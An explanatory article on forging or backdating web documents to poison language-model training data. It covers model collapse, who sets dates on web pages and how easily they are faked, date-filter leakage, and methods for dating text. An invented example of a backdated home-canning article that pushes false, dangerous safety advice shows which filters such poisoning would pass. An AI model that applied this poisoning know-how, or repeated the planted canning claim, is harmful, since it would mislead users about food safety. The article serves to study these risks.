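# Backdated and fake-vintage documents as a way to poison AI training data

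## Why is text from before 2022 treated as more trustworthy?

Backdated text carries a date earlier than when it was written. Forgers have backdated letters, deeds and diaries for centuries, usually to fool a court, a buyer or a historian. Generative AI has given them another possible target, the huge collections of text that companies use to train language models. Many researchers think text from before late 2022 was almost certainly written by people, so a harmful passage with a false old date might get past checks that would stop it if it carried its real date. How much an attacker could gain depends first on why people trust the old date.

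### From web page to training data

A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the web. Meta's first Llama model was pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and its third on 15 trillion (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has scanned the public web since 2008 and now publishes a new crawl about once a month. Each crawl stores pages with their capture date, the date the crawler fetched them. Developers then extract the main text, remove duplicates and run automatic filters for language and quality. The remaining text is still too large for anyone to read more than a small fraction of it.

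Filters catch many bad pages, but not all. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked the output of Nepenthes, a tool that site owners use to trap AI crawlers in a maze of computer-generated gibberish. Common Crawl captured 53 pages of one such maze in 2025, 36 of them in two crawls. The researchers searched the 443 million documents from those two crawls in FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus, and found one maze page. It contained the phrase "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. One page in 36 is a low rate, but these pages were gibberish. A quality filter would have much less to detect in a fluent page containing a false claim.

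Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The change may be a wrong answer to a common question or a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when a particular phrase is present. Researchers have produced both in experiments.

### The steel comparison

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Language models could write passable paragraphs before then, but few people had access to one. On 5 December, the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald suggested in a post that future AI might need data from before 2022, much as particle detectors need steel from before nuclear contamination. *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025) traces the comparison to that post and to several other people who came up with it independently.

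Swan's *Epochs of contamination*, a column for Lab News, says that fallout from the bombs of 1945 and some two thousand nuclear tests left traces of plutonium-239 and strontium-90 in newly made steel. A radiation detector made of this steel would pick up its own radiation, so instrument makers looked for older metal, often from sunken ships. One source was the German fleet that Admiral Ludwig von Reuter scuttled in 1919, according to The Register (2025).

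In March 2023 John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, registered the domain lowbackgroundsteel.ai and began posting about collections of data from before the AI boom. In a discussion of his June 2025 blog post on the subject, one commenter wrote that ideally somebody would have put cryptographic timestamps on all available data in about 2015.

Another project, the software library wordfreq, reports how common a word is in many languages. Its maintainer Robyn Speer, who publishes as rspeer, describes the figures as a snapshot of usage through about 2021. Speer does not expect to update them, having lost any reasonable way to collect reliable ones. Contamination is only part of the reason. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer also objects that bulk collection of text now mostly feeds generative AI, and wants no part in that.

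The comparison with steel fails in two ways. Modern steelmaking produces clean metal again, as Swan points out, but the web shows no sign of a similar recovery. More importantly for forgery, a laboratory can measure whether a piece of steel is clean, so a dealer who passed off new steel as old would run a serious risk of being caught. Anyone checking text has to rely on detectors that make mistakes and dates that somebody typed.

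### How much of the web is machine-written

The largest count comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, ran two AI detectors on them, and corrected statistically for false alarms and misses. They estimate that by August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share was 32.8% on English-only pages and 17.0% on pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .edu and .gov.

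The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower figure in the same archive, 10% of English pages in July 2026. Both teams used the detector Open Pangram. Pew reported the raw share of pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues adjusted for AI text it missed and excluded pages with under 500 characters of text. That probably explains some of the roughly threefold difference, but it is hard to say how much.

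These shares cover everything on the web, including old pages, and the estimates for new pages are different. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages month by month from the Internet Archive and classed about 35% of newly published websites in mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew also found 35% among pages in its July 2026 sample with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The marketing agency Graphite counted only articles and lists. Its report *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* puts the machine-written share at 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026, level for over a year. The result depends heavily on how one classifies an article that a person outlined and a machine rewrote, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes. The share seems to be much lower in newspapers. Visokay and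 colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that detected AI use in roughly 9%.

These studies also depend on old dates. To measure how often a detector flags human writing as AI, the researchers need text that people certainly wrote, so they use text from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues use crawls from before 2022, so they rely on capture dates recorded by Common Crawl. Graphite relies on claimed dates, which are the dates stated on the pages themselves. It took 15,700 articles with stated dates between January 2020 and November 2022, assumed that people had written them, and counted every article flagged as AI as a detector error. The three detectors each flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of the articles, or about 210 to 290. If any of those were recent AI-written pages with false dates, Graphite would have counted them as false alarms. The low rate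 is still reassuring, because it suggests that detectable AI text with a date from that period is rare on the ordinary web.

Pew Research Center's dates have a different weakness, since it reports in its methodology that only 10% to 15% of the pages in a crawl carry a publication date in their code.

### Model collapse

Much of the worry about machine-written text comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). Model collapse is the decline of models that learn from the output of earlier models. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* (Burden, Chiodo and colleagues) explains the mechanism with an example about hats. Suppose 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue. A random sample of 20 people has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of containing no red hats. A model that learns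 from such a sample may write only about blue hats. Its output then joins the pool from which the next sample comes, so red hats become even rarer and eventually vanish.

The mathematical version starts with n real data points from a bell curve. Each round estimates the mean and spread of the current points, draws n new points from the estimated curve, and discards the old ones. Shumailov's team proved that the expected distance between the latest curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues rework the proof and show that the spread shrinks towards zero, so rare values disappear, while the mean drifts at random, which increases the distance. Shumailov's team also ran an experiment with a small language model called OPT-125M. The first model learned from Wikipedia text, and each later one learned from the previous model's output. Errors in predicting real text rose,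 then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models also produced sentences that the first would never have produced.

These findings assume that each generation of models discards the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead kept the real data, added each model's output to it and trained on the mixture. The models did not collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues report that others have since proved the same for simplified models, even when the human share of the data shrinks towards zero. They add that, in one simple model, the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. For a web's worth of text, that comes to trillions of generations. They do expect some loss of rare material, but do not know how much.

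Researchers still disagree about when synthetic data causes model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also holds that a small proportion can start a collapse, and cites a proof that a high ratio of real data is critical for stability. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, with some authors counting any rise in error and others only a rise without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares the result with training on the same amount of natural data, which is a stricter test than whether errors stay bounded.

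The critics seem to be right that catastrophe is unlikely, since developers do not throw away the old web and models trained on recent crawls have kept getting better. But even the critics' remedy requires keeping some human-written text, and a date before 2022 is the easiest way to recognise it.

### Prices, licences and filters

Burden and colleagues argue that pre-2022 data is scarce and useful, but they quote no price for it. They fear that firms which already hold it will shut out newcomers, and they propose duties to share it, perhaps through a trusted international body that collects royalties. Their argument is based on how model collapse would affect latecomers. They mention that data holders and AI developers now sign contracts, but do not suggest that older text earns more under them. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the leading laboratories collected the old web long ago,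 so the biggest buyers might not bother to pay for it.

Developers' filtering rules indicate that they do not distrust text simply for being recent. If they did, they would set a cutoff date, after which text stays out of the corpus, around 2022. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists the cutoffs that developers state, which run from June 2024 for OpenAI's gpt-oss to June 2026 for Anthropic's current models.

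Some researchers do filter by date, but for another reason. *DatedGPT* (2026) divides web text by crawl year into twelve sets, from 2013 to 2024, so that a model tested on past events cannot have read how they turned out. Vintage language models, which learn only from text before a chosen historical date, have a similar aim. People who clean a corpus by hand seem to care more about bad websites than about the year. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) describes the cleaning of CLASSLA-web, a set of South Slavic web corpora. Its compilers inspected the most frequent domains and removed 1% of the text from the 2021 and 2022 crawls and 15 times as much from the 2024 crawl, a rise they blame on text generators.

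The greater trust in older text is mostly a matter of opinion and research practice. This limits what a forger could gain from backdating a document, because an old date won't help it get past a filter that ignores dates.

### What an old date can support

"Trustworthy" combines three claims: that a person wrote the text, that it is accurate, and that nobody has tampered with it. A genuine date before ChatGPT's release is strong evidence that a person wrote the text. The commercial detector Pew used found very little AI text in crawls from 2021 and 2022. The evidence is not perfect, because spam software and machine translation existed before ChatGPT.

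A pre-2022 date is weak evidence that a text is accurate. The older web was full of mistakes, hoaxes and bad advice, and even Swan, who calls pre-2022 content precious, says that it "contains a lot of crap". It is also unclear whether the newer web is less accurate. Dolezal and colleagues checked factual statements in their monthly samples and found no significant link between the share of AI text and the rate of error, although about three quarters of the American adults they surveyed believed there was one. With 33 months of samples, the study could have missed a modest effect but would probably have detected a large one.

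The reasoning becomes circular if someone may have tampered with the documents. An old date suggests a human author only if the date is accurate, and Burden and colleagues warn that date stamps are easy to change. A poisoner may also write a harmful page without using AI, and an AI detector should not flag that page because its text is human-written.

In an invented example, a man writes a short article on bottling vegetables at home in March 2026, hoping that future models will repeat its advice. The article says, wrongly and dangerously, that an hour in boiling water makes green beans safe to keep for years. He posts it on the website of a made-up gardening club with the date 12 June 2011, which makes it backdated text. If he also imitates the chatty style of a 2011 blog and mentions nothing that happened later, it is fake-vintage text. Misdated is a broader term that covers both forgeries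 and accidents, such as a website move that puts the wrong year on an honest article. Common Crawl first captures the page in April 2026. A filter that uses the date on the page would group the article with human-written text from 2011, while one that uses the capture date would group it with other pages from 2026.

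## What does the date on a digital text rest on, and how often is it wrong?

The gardening-club article is dated 12 June 2011 on the page and April 2026 in Common Crawl's records. Many digital texts have more than two dates, set by different people and machines. A forger can fake some of them in seconds but has no access to others, so it helps to know who or what set each date and whether they can change it later.

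### Who sets each date

| Date | Who sets it | Can that party change it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the text, such as a line under the headline | The author or editor | Yes, by editing the page |
| Page metadata (date fields in the page's code) | The site's publishing software, usually from a date that the owner can type in | Yes |
| Server header (a "last modified" line that accompanies the page) | The site's web server | Yes, if the owner controls the server |
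| Platform timestamp, such as the time on a social media post | The platform's computers | The platform can; users can only if its rules allow it |
| File property, such as a document's creation date | The clock of the computer that made the file | Yes, and so can anyone with a copy |
| Library catalogue entry | A cataloguer or, in open archives, whoever uploads the file | Yes, by correcting the record |
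| Capture date | The crawler or archive that fetched the page | The archive could; the page's owner has no access to it |

A forger who runs his own website controls the date in the text, the metadata and the server header. With most blogging software, he can type 12 June 2011 into one box and the software puts that date under the headline, in the metadata and often in the web address, so finding the same date in all three places is hardly better evidence than finding it in one. The server header is often useless even on legitimate sites, because many assemble each page on request and send either the time of the visit or no date.

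A platform timestamp is stronger because somebody other than the author records it, but blogging services commonly let users pick the publication date. In Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code, the date on a change comes from the programmer's computer. Dates in file properties have the same weakness, and copying or converting a file can reset them by accident. A file may still contain other traces that expose a forger. A librarian rarely has a reason to lie about a book's date, but usually copies it from the title page, and the catalog entry may describe a whole series instead of one volume.

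Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to date 5,565 pieces of web evidence from a collection of fact-checked claims. The web address gave a date for 9.6% of them and page metadata for another 30.5%. For 40.5% the only date was an archive's capture date, and for 19.4% they found none. They ranked a date in the address as the most reliable and used a capture date only as a last resort. That order makes sense for learning when a page came out, if publishers are honest. Anyone looking for forgeries would have to reverse it, because the publisher chooses both the address and the metadata.

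### Earliest and latest possible dates

Evidence about a text's age usually sets either a latest or an earliest possible date. Proof that the text existed by a certain date sets the latest, and a detail that nobody could have written before a certain date sets the earliest. Common Crawl's copy of the gardening article shows that it existed by April 2026. The article could still date from 2011 or any year in between, since the page could have been online for years before the crawler found it.

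The earliest possible date has to come from other evidence, usually the content. If the article recommended a jar that went on sale in 2019, nobody could have written that passage in 2011. A careful forger leaves such details out, so the earliest possible date remains unknown.

The lack of an archived copy from before 2026 is weak evidence that a page on a small gardening site is new, because crawlers can miss such pages for years. The evidence is stronger if an archive crawled the site often, and stronger still if it holds a 2015 copy of the same address with different content. Even then, the text could have appeared somewhere else first.

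Owners of genuinely old text can more easily show its age. If Common Crawl captured an article in 2012, the article existed by then, unless someone has tampered with the stored copy or its date. A cryptographic timestamp likewise shows that a file existed by a certain time. This evidence covers only the words in the stored copy, and the page now at the same address may be different.

Lu and Setiawan accepted a capture as evidence only if it came before the claim they were checking. In one of their comparisons, this rule left 54% of the 2,513 claims with no evidence that the researchers could date to before the claim.

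Language models can treat the date a text was collected as the date of its contents. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave five models two versions of the same Wikipedia page and asked a question about a particular day. One version was labelled as collected on that day and the other as collected the day after. Swapping the labels without changing the text lowered the models' score against the later version's answer by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points across 595 pages. Instructions to ignore the collection date did not remove the effect. The models were reading documents to answer a question, so the experiment does not show how a date affects a model during training.

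### What gets past a date filter

Researchers who build AI forecasters often test them on questions whose outcomes are already known. The test is fair only if the forecaster sees no information from after the question opened, so researchers commonly use a search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. When later information gets through, they call it temporal leakage.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return pages containing information from after the filter date. They took 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They ran the queries on Google with the date filter set to the day the question opened, and fetched about 100 pages per question, 38,879 in all. A language model then scored each page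 from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

Information from after the cutoff appeared on 33.2% of the pages. For 71% of the questions, at least one page had a major leak (a score of 3 or 4), and for 41% at least one page gave the answer away. With the search engine DuckDuckGo, these figures were 34.5%, 81% and 55%. The figures for questions are high partly because each question had about a hundred pages, and one bad page was enough to count. The model that scored the pages also made some errors. On 134 pages that people had scored, it matched the human score 76% of the time (counting 0 and 1 as equal), and most of its mistakes were off by one step.

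El Lahib and colleagues found four ways for later information to get in:

- **Updated pages.** The filter returned a database of North Korean missile launches for a question that opened in November 2021. The database dated from 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023.
- **Related content.** A 2016 article contained nothing new in its main text. A box of related articles beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023, which settled the question.
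- **Telling omissions.** CNN's timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran from 1951 to 2025 and listed no war. A reader could infer the answer to a question about whether war would break out by 2024.
- **Wrong dates.** One page gave 2020 as the year of its last update, yet it mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

Only the page about Finland has a plainly false date. The missile database did first appear in 2017, but its date describes an earlier version of the text. The 33.2% figure is closer to the rate at which a date filter lets later material through, which is more useful to somebody assembling a corpus of old text from live websites. It is not an error rate for the dates on web pages, because the study does not count how many pages have each problem. The rate was higher for older questions, at 46% for those that opened in 2021 and 27% for those from 2025,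 presumably because the older pages had had longer to change.

The leaks were large enough to spoil the forecasting tests. El Lahib and colleagues had a model answer 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 and measured its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (lower is better). Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks. The same model had also judged the pages for leaks, so it may have misread some of them the same way both times, but the difference is large.

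Some newer systems check the content as well as the date. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) instructs a language model to read every search result with a publication date before the cutoff and look for direct descriptions of later events. This should catch the page about Finland but would let through the gardening article, which describes no events.

### Old text in new crawls

Storing a crawl when it is made prevents later edits, but the crawl's date can still be misleading. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) compared the cutoff date that a developer states for a model with what they call its effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that the model matches best. They collected monthly versions of the 5,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how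 badly a model predicts a text, and it tends to be low on text from the training data. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity.

For models trained on a corpus called the Pile, perplexity was lowest for Wikipedia versions from March 2020, exactly when the corpus's compilers had taken their copy. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest for versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in it came from versions before 2023. Many were copies in web crawls, and a crawl from 2023 could contain versions going back to 2016. Developers' software for removing duplicates missed many that differed only slightly. Another corpus, RefinedWeb, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained Wikipedia articles that other sites had copied.

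In these cases the text is older than its capture date, the reverse of backdating, so the error doesn't help anyone get new text past a filter for old text. But a developer who wants only text from before 2022 would lose a lot of old writing that crawlers found late if they filtered by capture date. Filtering by the dates on the pages would keep that writing, along with anything a forger had backdated.

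Later studies also find that a corpus may not have one clear end date. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the training corpus of the open model OLMo-2 for exact passages from the Federal Reserve's statements and minutes. The latest matches dated from 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. They also tried two statistical tests meant to show whether a model has seen a document, and found that the scores mostly reflected the document's era and type. *LLMLagBench* (2025) instead tests a model's knowledge of events over time and finds where its answers deteriorate. For xAI's Grok-4 that happened in late 2024, when the model also began refusing to answer. This method can find roughly where a model's knowledge stops, but a few misdated documents would not change the result.

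### Vintage language models as a test

Vintage language models provide a kind of natural experiment on how reliable the dates on digital texts are. The people who build them have a strong reason to get dates right, because the models are meant to exclude text written after a cutoff. Mistakes are also fairly easy to see, because if a model with a 1930 cutoff can describe the Second World War, later information has got into its training data.

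Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They filtered the corpus to remove documents containing anachronistic phrases. Even so, when asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The announcement's text attributes this answer to an earlier model with 7 billion parameters, but a caption attributes it to the 13-billion one. The larger model can also give some details about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany.

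Levine and colleagues suggest that modern documents with faulty dates, or old books with modern introductions and footnotes, may have got into the corpus. They do not trace the later knowledge to particular documents, and it could have come in other ways. They found that recent transcription software, which uses AI to read scanned pages, sometimes inserts modern facts. They also trained the chat version partly on conversations with a current Claude model, which might have passed on later knowledge. Talkie is therefore good evidence that later information got past the filter, but weaker evidence that false dates let it in.

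TypewriterLM shows the cause more clearly. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained this 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens dated from 1700 to 1913. They asked it and several other vintage models about 1,744 historical events, and counted correct answers about events after a model's cutoff as leakage. Under their strict standard, an answer had to give the correct year and some correct detail that was not in the question. The relaxed standard required only the detail.

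| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled, strict / relaxed | Later events recalled, strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, before chat training | 1913 | 0.9% / 6.1% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, larger chat training set | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, smaller chat training set | 1913 | 3.6% / 20.5% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
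| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

A low leakage rate is weak evidence of a clean corpus when the model also recalls little from its own period. TypewriterLM's leakage rate of 0.1% is about one event out of 1,168, but the model recalled only 6.2% of events from its own period, which its corpus must have covered at length. If a hundred later events had got into the corpus with the same coverage, only about six would show up in the test. A later event that appears in one misfiled volume would probably be even less likely to show up. TimeCapsuleLLM could not correctly answer a single question about any period under the strict standard, so its perfect leakage score is almost no evidence that its corpus is clean.

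Talkie's result is more informative because it recalled over a third of the earlier events. If its corpus had covered many famous later events well, it should have recalled some of them under the strict standard, but it recalled none. However, in an earlier run of the same test, talkie gave a correct answer about the New Deal starting in 1933, so a single round of questions can miss knowledge the model has. The relaxed figures may overstate recall by giving credit for plausible guesses, and Luo and colleagues treat them as an upper bound.

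Luo and colleagues then looked for the source of two leaks. TypewriterLM's output had included the claim that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, five years after the model's cutoff. The corpus contains a passage on this in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. Output from an earlier version had included a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and they found a matching passage in the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which goes back to 1789. In both cases the catalogue gave the year the series began, so the filter accepted every later volume under that date. They call these "potential" sources because finding a passage does not prove that the model learned from it, but the dating error is clear. They could not trace a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

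These errors were accidents. Cataloguers had described a series in the usual way, and a filter then treated its starting year as the date of every volume. The errors show how weak the checks were, because a volume that openly discussed a 1964 law got into a collection meant to end in 1913. They don't show that anyone has attacked a corpus, or how often an attack would work. A forged text would be harder to spot by its content. The misdated volumes came from Harvard's library, though, and a forger would still need to get a text into a source that corpus builders trust.

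Another family of models did better on a smaller test. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with a cutoff at the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. Each version had to complete the same six sentences about major events, such as the outbreak of SARS in 2003. The models completed 76 of 80 correctly when the event fell before their cutoff and 0 of 76 when it fell after. Because they recalled earlier events so reliably, the zero suggests that their training data contained little misdated text about events that famous. The test is weak evidence about obscure subjects, where a single misdated document might be a model's only source. He and colleagues acknowledge that digitised print may carry wrong dates.

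### How often library dates are wrong

People who use digital libraries already knew about the problem with series. In *Research Topic*, a 2021 message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Fred Shapiro wrote that most of the misdatings in Google Books and the Internet Archive came from assigning the first year of a serial to its later issues. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) describe the Harvard collection that supplied nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus. They left periodicals out of their count of dates because the date fields for periodicals tend to give the lifespan of the publication. After also removing blank and incomplete dates, they had a usable year for only 67.8% of about 1.08 million records.

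No single error rate covers all libraries, partly because studies count different things. Some dates are missing, as with 13% of a research collection of around 250,000 volumes from HathiTrust, a large digital library. Others are correct but describe something other than the text. *DataCite as a novel bibliometric source* (2017) describes a photograph whose record lists 1929, the year it was taken, as its publication year. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) compared two large databases of research papers and found few outright mistakes in publication years. When the databases disagreed on the year, one had usually recorded when a paper went online and the other when the journal issue appeared.

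Reprints cause the opposite error by making old text look newer. *Estimating the Date of First Publication in a Large-Scale Digital Library* (Bamman, Carney and colleagues, 2017) tested ways to correct for this in HathiTrust, using 2,706 books dated by hand. The best method simply compared catalogue records to identify copies of the same work, and it outperformed dating the books from their text. However, this method relies on accurate records, and a forger could supply a false record along with a false book.

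A low average error rate can also hide years with many errors. *Can we use Google Scholar to identify highly-cited documents?* (2018) studied 64,000 Google Scholar search results and found very few date errors overall, but the error rates for 2012 and 2013, the last two years in the sample, were 30% and 76%.

The most thorough audit is *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), which examined a Polish corpus of 298,102 files, nearly all from the Internet Archive, that were supposed to date from 1800 to 1918. Kocur searched them for words and phrases that should not appear in that period, such as modern copyright notices and references to later years. The name Hitler turned up in 331 files. Kocur removed 3,733 files in total. Some were duplicates, empty files or works that their library openly classed as later. The rest, about 1% of the collection, were removed because they seemed to contain later text.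 These are suspected rather than proven errors, because some old scans contain modern additions and some apparent anachronisms are misreadings, like an encyclopedia's "1989" that was really 1289.

Comparing one catalogue date with another would not have found these files. Where a file's identifier also contained a year, that year matched the catalogue date for 98.6% of documents, but the same library may have supplied both. Kocur also checked the origin of 3,978 files from outside the Polish digital libraries and found 13 scans from lending collections that hold modern editions still in copyright. The date field had flagged none of them. The word searches caught many other files because the writers had not tried to hide when they were writing. Kocur concedes that a later text would pass if it avoided modern vocabulary and references to its own time, as a forger would try to do.

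## How closely can a text be dated from its language?

Kocur's searches used only the words on the page, and they caught later texts that the catalogue dates had missed. Automatic text dating tries to go further by using a document's content to estimate when it was written, usually to the year or month. The survey *It's High Time* (2025) describes it as a tool for documents whose recorded dates are missing or unreliable. If it worked well enough, a developer could check every claimed date against the wording and throw out documents that didn't match, including the gardening-club article.

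### Counting words by period

The simplest methods compare a document's words with the words that were common in each period. An influential version comes from de Jong, Rode and Hiemstra (2005), in *Temporal Language Models for the Disclosure of Historical Text*. A program sorts texts of known date into periods and calculates what share of each period's words every word makes up. It then gives each period a score for the undated document:

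Score(d, p) = sum, over every word w in d, of P(w|d) × log [ P(w|p) / P(w|C) ]

P(w|d) is the word's share of document d, P(w|p) its share of all text from period p, and P(w|C) its share of the whole collection. A word raises a period's score if it is more common in that period than in the whole collection, and lowers the score if it is less common. A word equally common in both adds nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The program picks the period with the highest score.

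The word "tsunami", for example, was common in the news in late 2004 and 2005. Suppose a ten-word document contains "tsunami" and "Baghdad" once each, and its other eight words are equally common in every period. The frequencies below, in uses per million words, are invented.

| Word | Whole collection | 2003 | 2005 | Adds to 2003 score | Adds to 2005 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tsunami | 10 | 1 | 40 | 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.23 | 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14 |
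| Baghdad | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.07 | 0.1 × ln 1 = 0 |
| Total | | | | −0.16 | 0.14 |

The program would choose 2005. If "tsunami" had never appeared in the 2003 texts, its share would be zero, the logarithm would be minus infinity, and that word alone would rule out 2003. Programs prevent this with smoothing, which gives every word a small probability in every period. This is sensible because people did write about tsunamis before 2004, and a sample of old text never contains every word in use. But smoothing also makes the program treat a word nobody could have used in 2003 as merely unlikely.

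The tsunami example and this version of the formula come from Kanhabua and Nørvåg's *Improving Temporal Language Models For Determining Time of Non-Timestamped Documents*. They used about 9,000 archived web pages, mostly from news sites, covering about eight years. They trained the program on ten sources and tested it on 1,000 documents from five others. The basic formula gave the right year for 54% of them. This rose to 72% when they added language processing, such as recognising "United States" as a single term, and gave more weight to words concentrated in a few periods.

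The program could also leave a document undated when its two best periods had similar scores. At the strictest setting, 91% of its dates were right, but it left most documents undated. The basic formula chose the exact week about as accurately as it chose the year. News is probably easier to date than most text, since different outlets cover the same events at the same time.

### Neural classifiers

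Word counts miss changes in meaning. Before the twentieth century, "broadcast" usually referred to sowing seed, and later it mostly meant transmitting by radio or television. *Time-Aware Language Modeling for Historical Text Dating* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes TALM, a dating system that uses such changes. The researchers trained a separate copy of BERT, a small language model, on each period's texts, which gave every word a different numerical representation for each period. TALM aligns these representations to make them comparable, learns which period's meanings fit a document, and combines evidence from the document's sections into a single estimate of its period.

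*Automatic Classification of Arabic Literature into Historical Eras* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a 2015 competition on dating newspaper text. *A ripple in time* (2023) describes a neural model that estimates the year of US State of the Union addresses.

| Texts | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | Right 50-year period: 73.3% | *Automatic Classification of Arabic Literature into Historical Eras* |
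| Royal Society papers, 1660–1880 | Right 20-year period: 62.8%; at most one period off: 88.3% | Ren and colleagues |
| Chinese dynastic histories | Right period: 86.7%; at most one period off: 93.5% | Ren and colleagues |
| State of the Union addresses | Typical error of 7.3 years for a passage, 4.5 for a whole address | *A ripple in time* |

When TALM misdates a text, it usually picks a neighbouring period. For instance, it confused the Later Jin with the Song, which are only about 13 years apart. Its scores may also be somewhat too high. Ren's team cut the texts into blocks of thirty sentences and divided the blocks at random between training and testing, so parts of the same book could end up in both. A program can then get the date right by recognising the book.

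Having the same authors in the training and test sets can make a large difference to how well a classifier appears to date text. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a simple word-counting classifier to distinguish extracts from older books from extracts from books first published in 2023 or later. Its AUC, the chance that it puts a random old and a random new text in the right order, was 0.91 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC fell to 0.80 when no author appeared in both sets.

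Large language models can also date a text correctly without analysing its language. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the dates of 1,054 works by known authors. A model can answer such questions from memory if its training data included a catalogue or an encyclopedia. This is useful for repairing library records, but it would not help date a newly forged blog post, which no one has catalogued.

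### Comparing models with different cutoffs

A researcher can also test a text's date by measuring its perplexity under each model in a series with successive cutoff dates. The yearly *DatedGPT* models are one such series, and Kocur lists another, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Models with cutoffs before the text's real date should predict it less well, especially if it contains names or phrases that were new at the time.

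*Shamela* (2016) describes an early version for Arabic, with a model for each century. The program ranked the centuries by how well their models predicted an undated text. In an earlier trial with texts of known date, it wrongly assigned many of them to two periods, probably because those periods had more training text and therefore better models. Compilations were also a problem, since one volume could contain writing from several centuries.

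Some texts are harder to predict than others, so *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff, recommends comparing any rise in perplexity with the result from a control model. Genuine texts can also be ahead of their time, which *Locating the Leading Edge of Cultural Change* (2024) measures by comparing each text with models of earlier and later periods. A genuine book that anticipated later writing would look suspicious in a check for backdated text.

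The approach works on averages. Perplexity for the 2020 version of *DatedGPT* rose steadily on company news headlines published after its cutoff, and the other versions showed the same pattern. But each measurement averages a whole quarter's headlines, which are full of new names and events, so the result doesn't show that the models could date a single page of gardening advice.

The reverse problem, estimating a model's cutoff from texts of known date, gives some idea of how imprecise dating can be. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models' actual cutoffs with estimates from their perplexity on monthly versions of Wikipedia. The estimates were wrong by 2.71 years on average. The error was only six months for the five models with cutoffs in September 2020, but between three and just over five years for the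 other eight. Old copies of pages in newer crawls, which Cheng and colleagues found in several corpora, probably explain much of the error.

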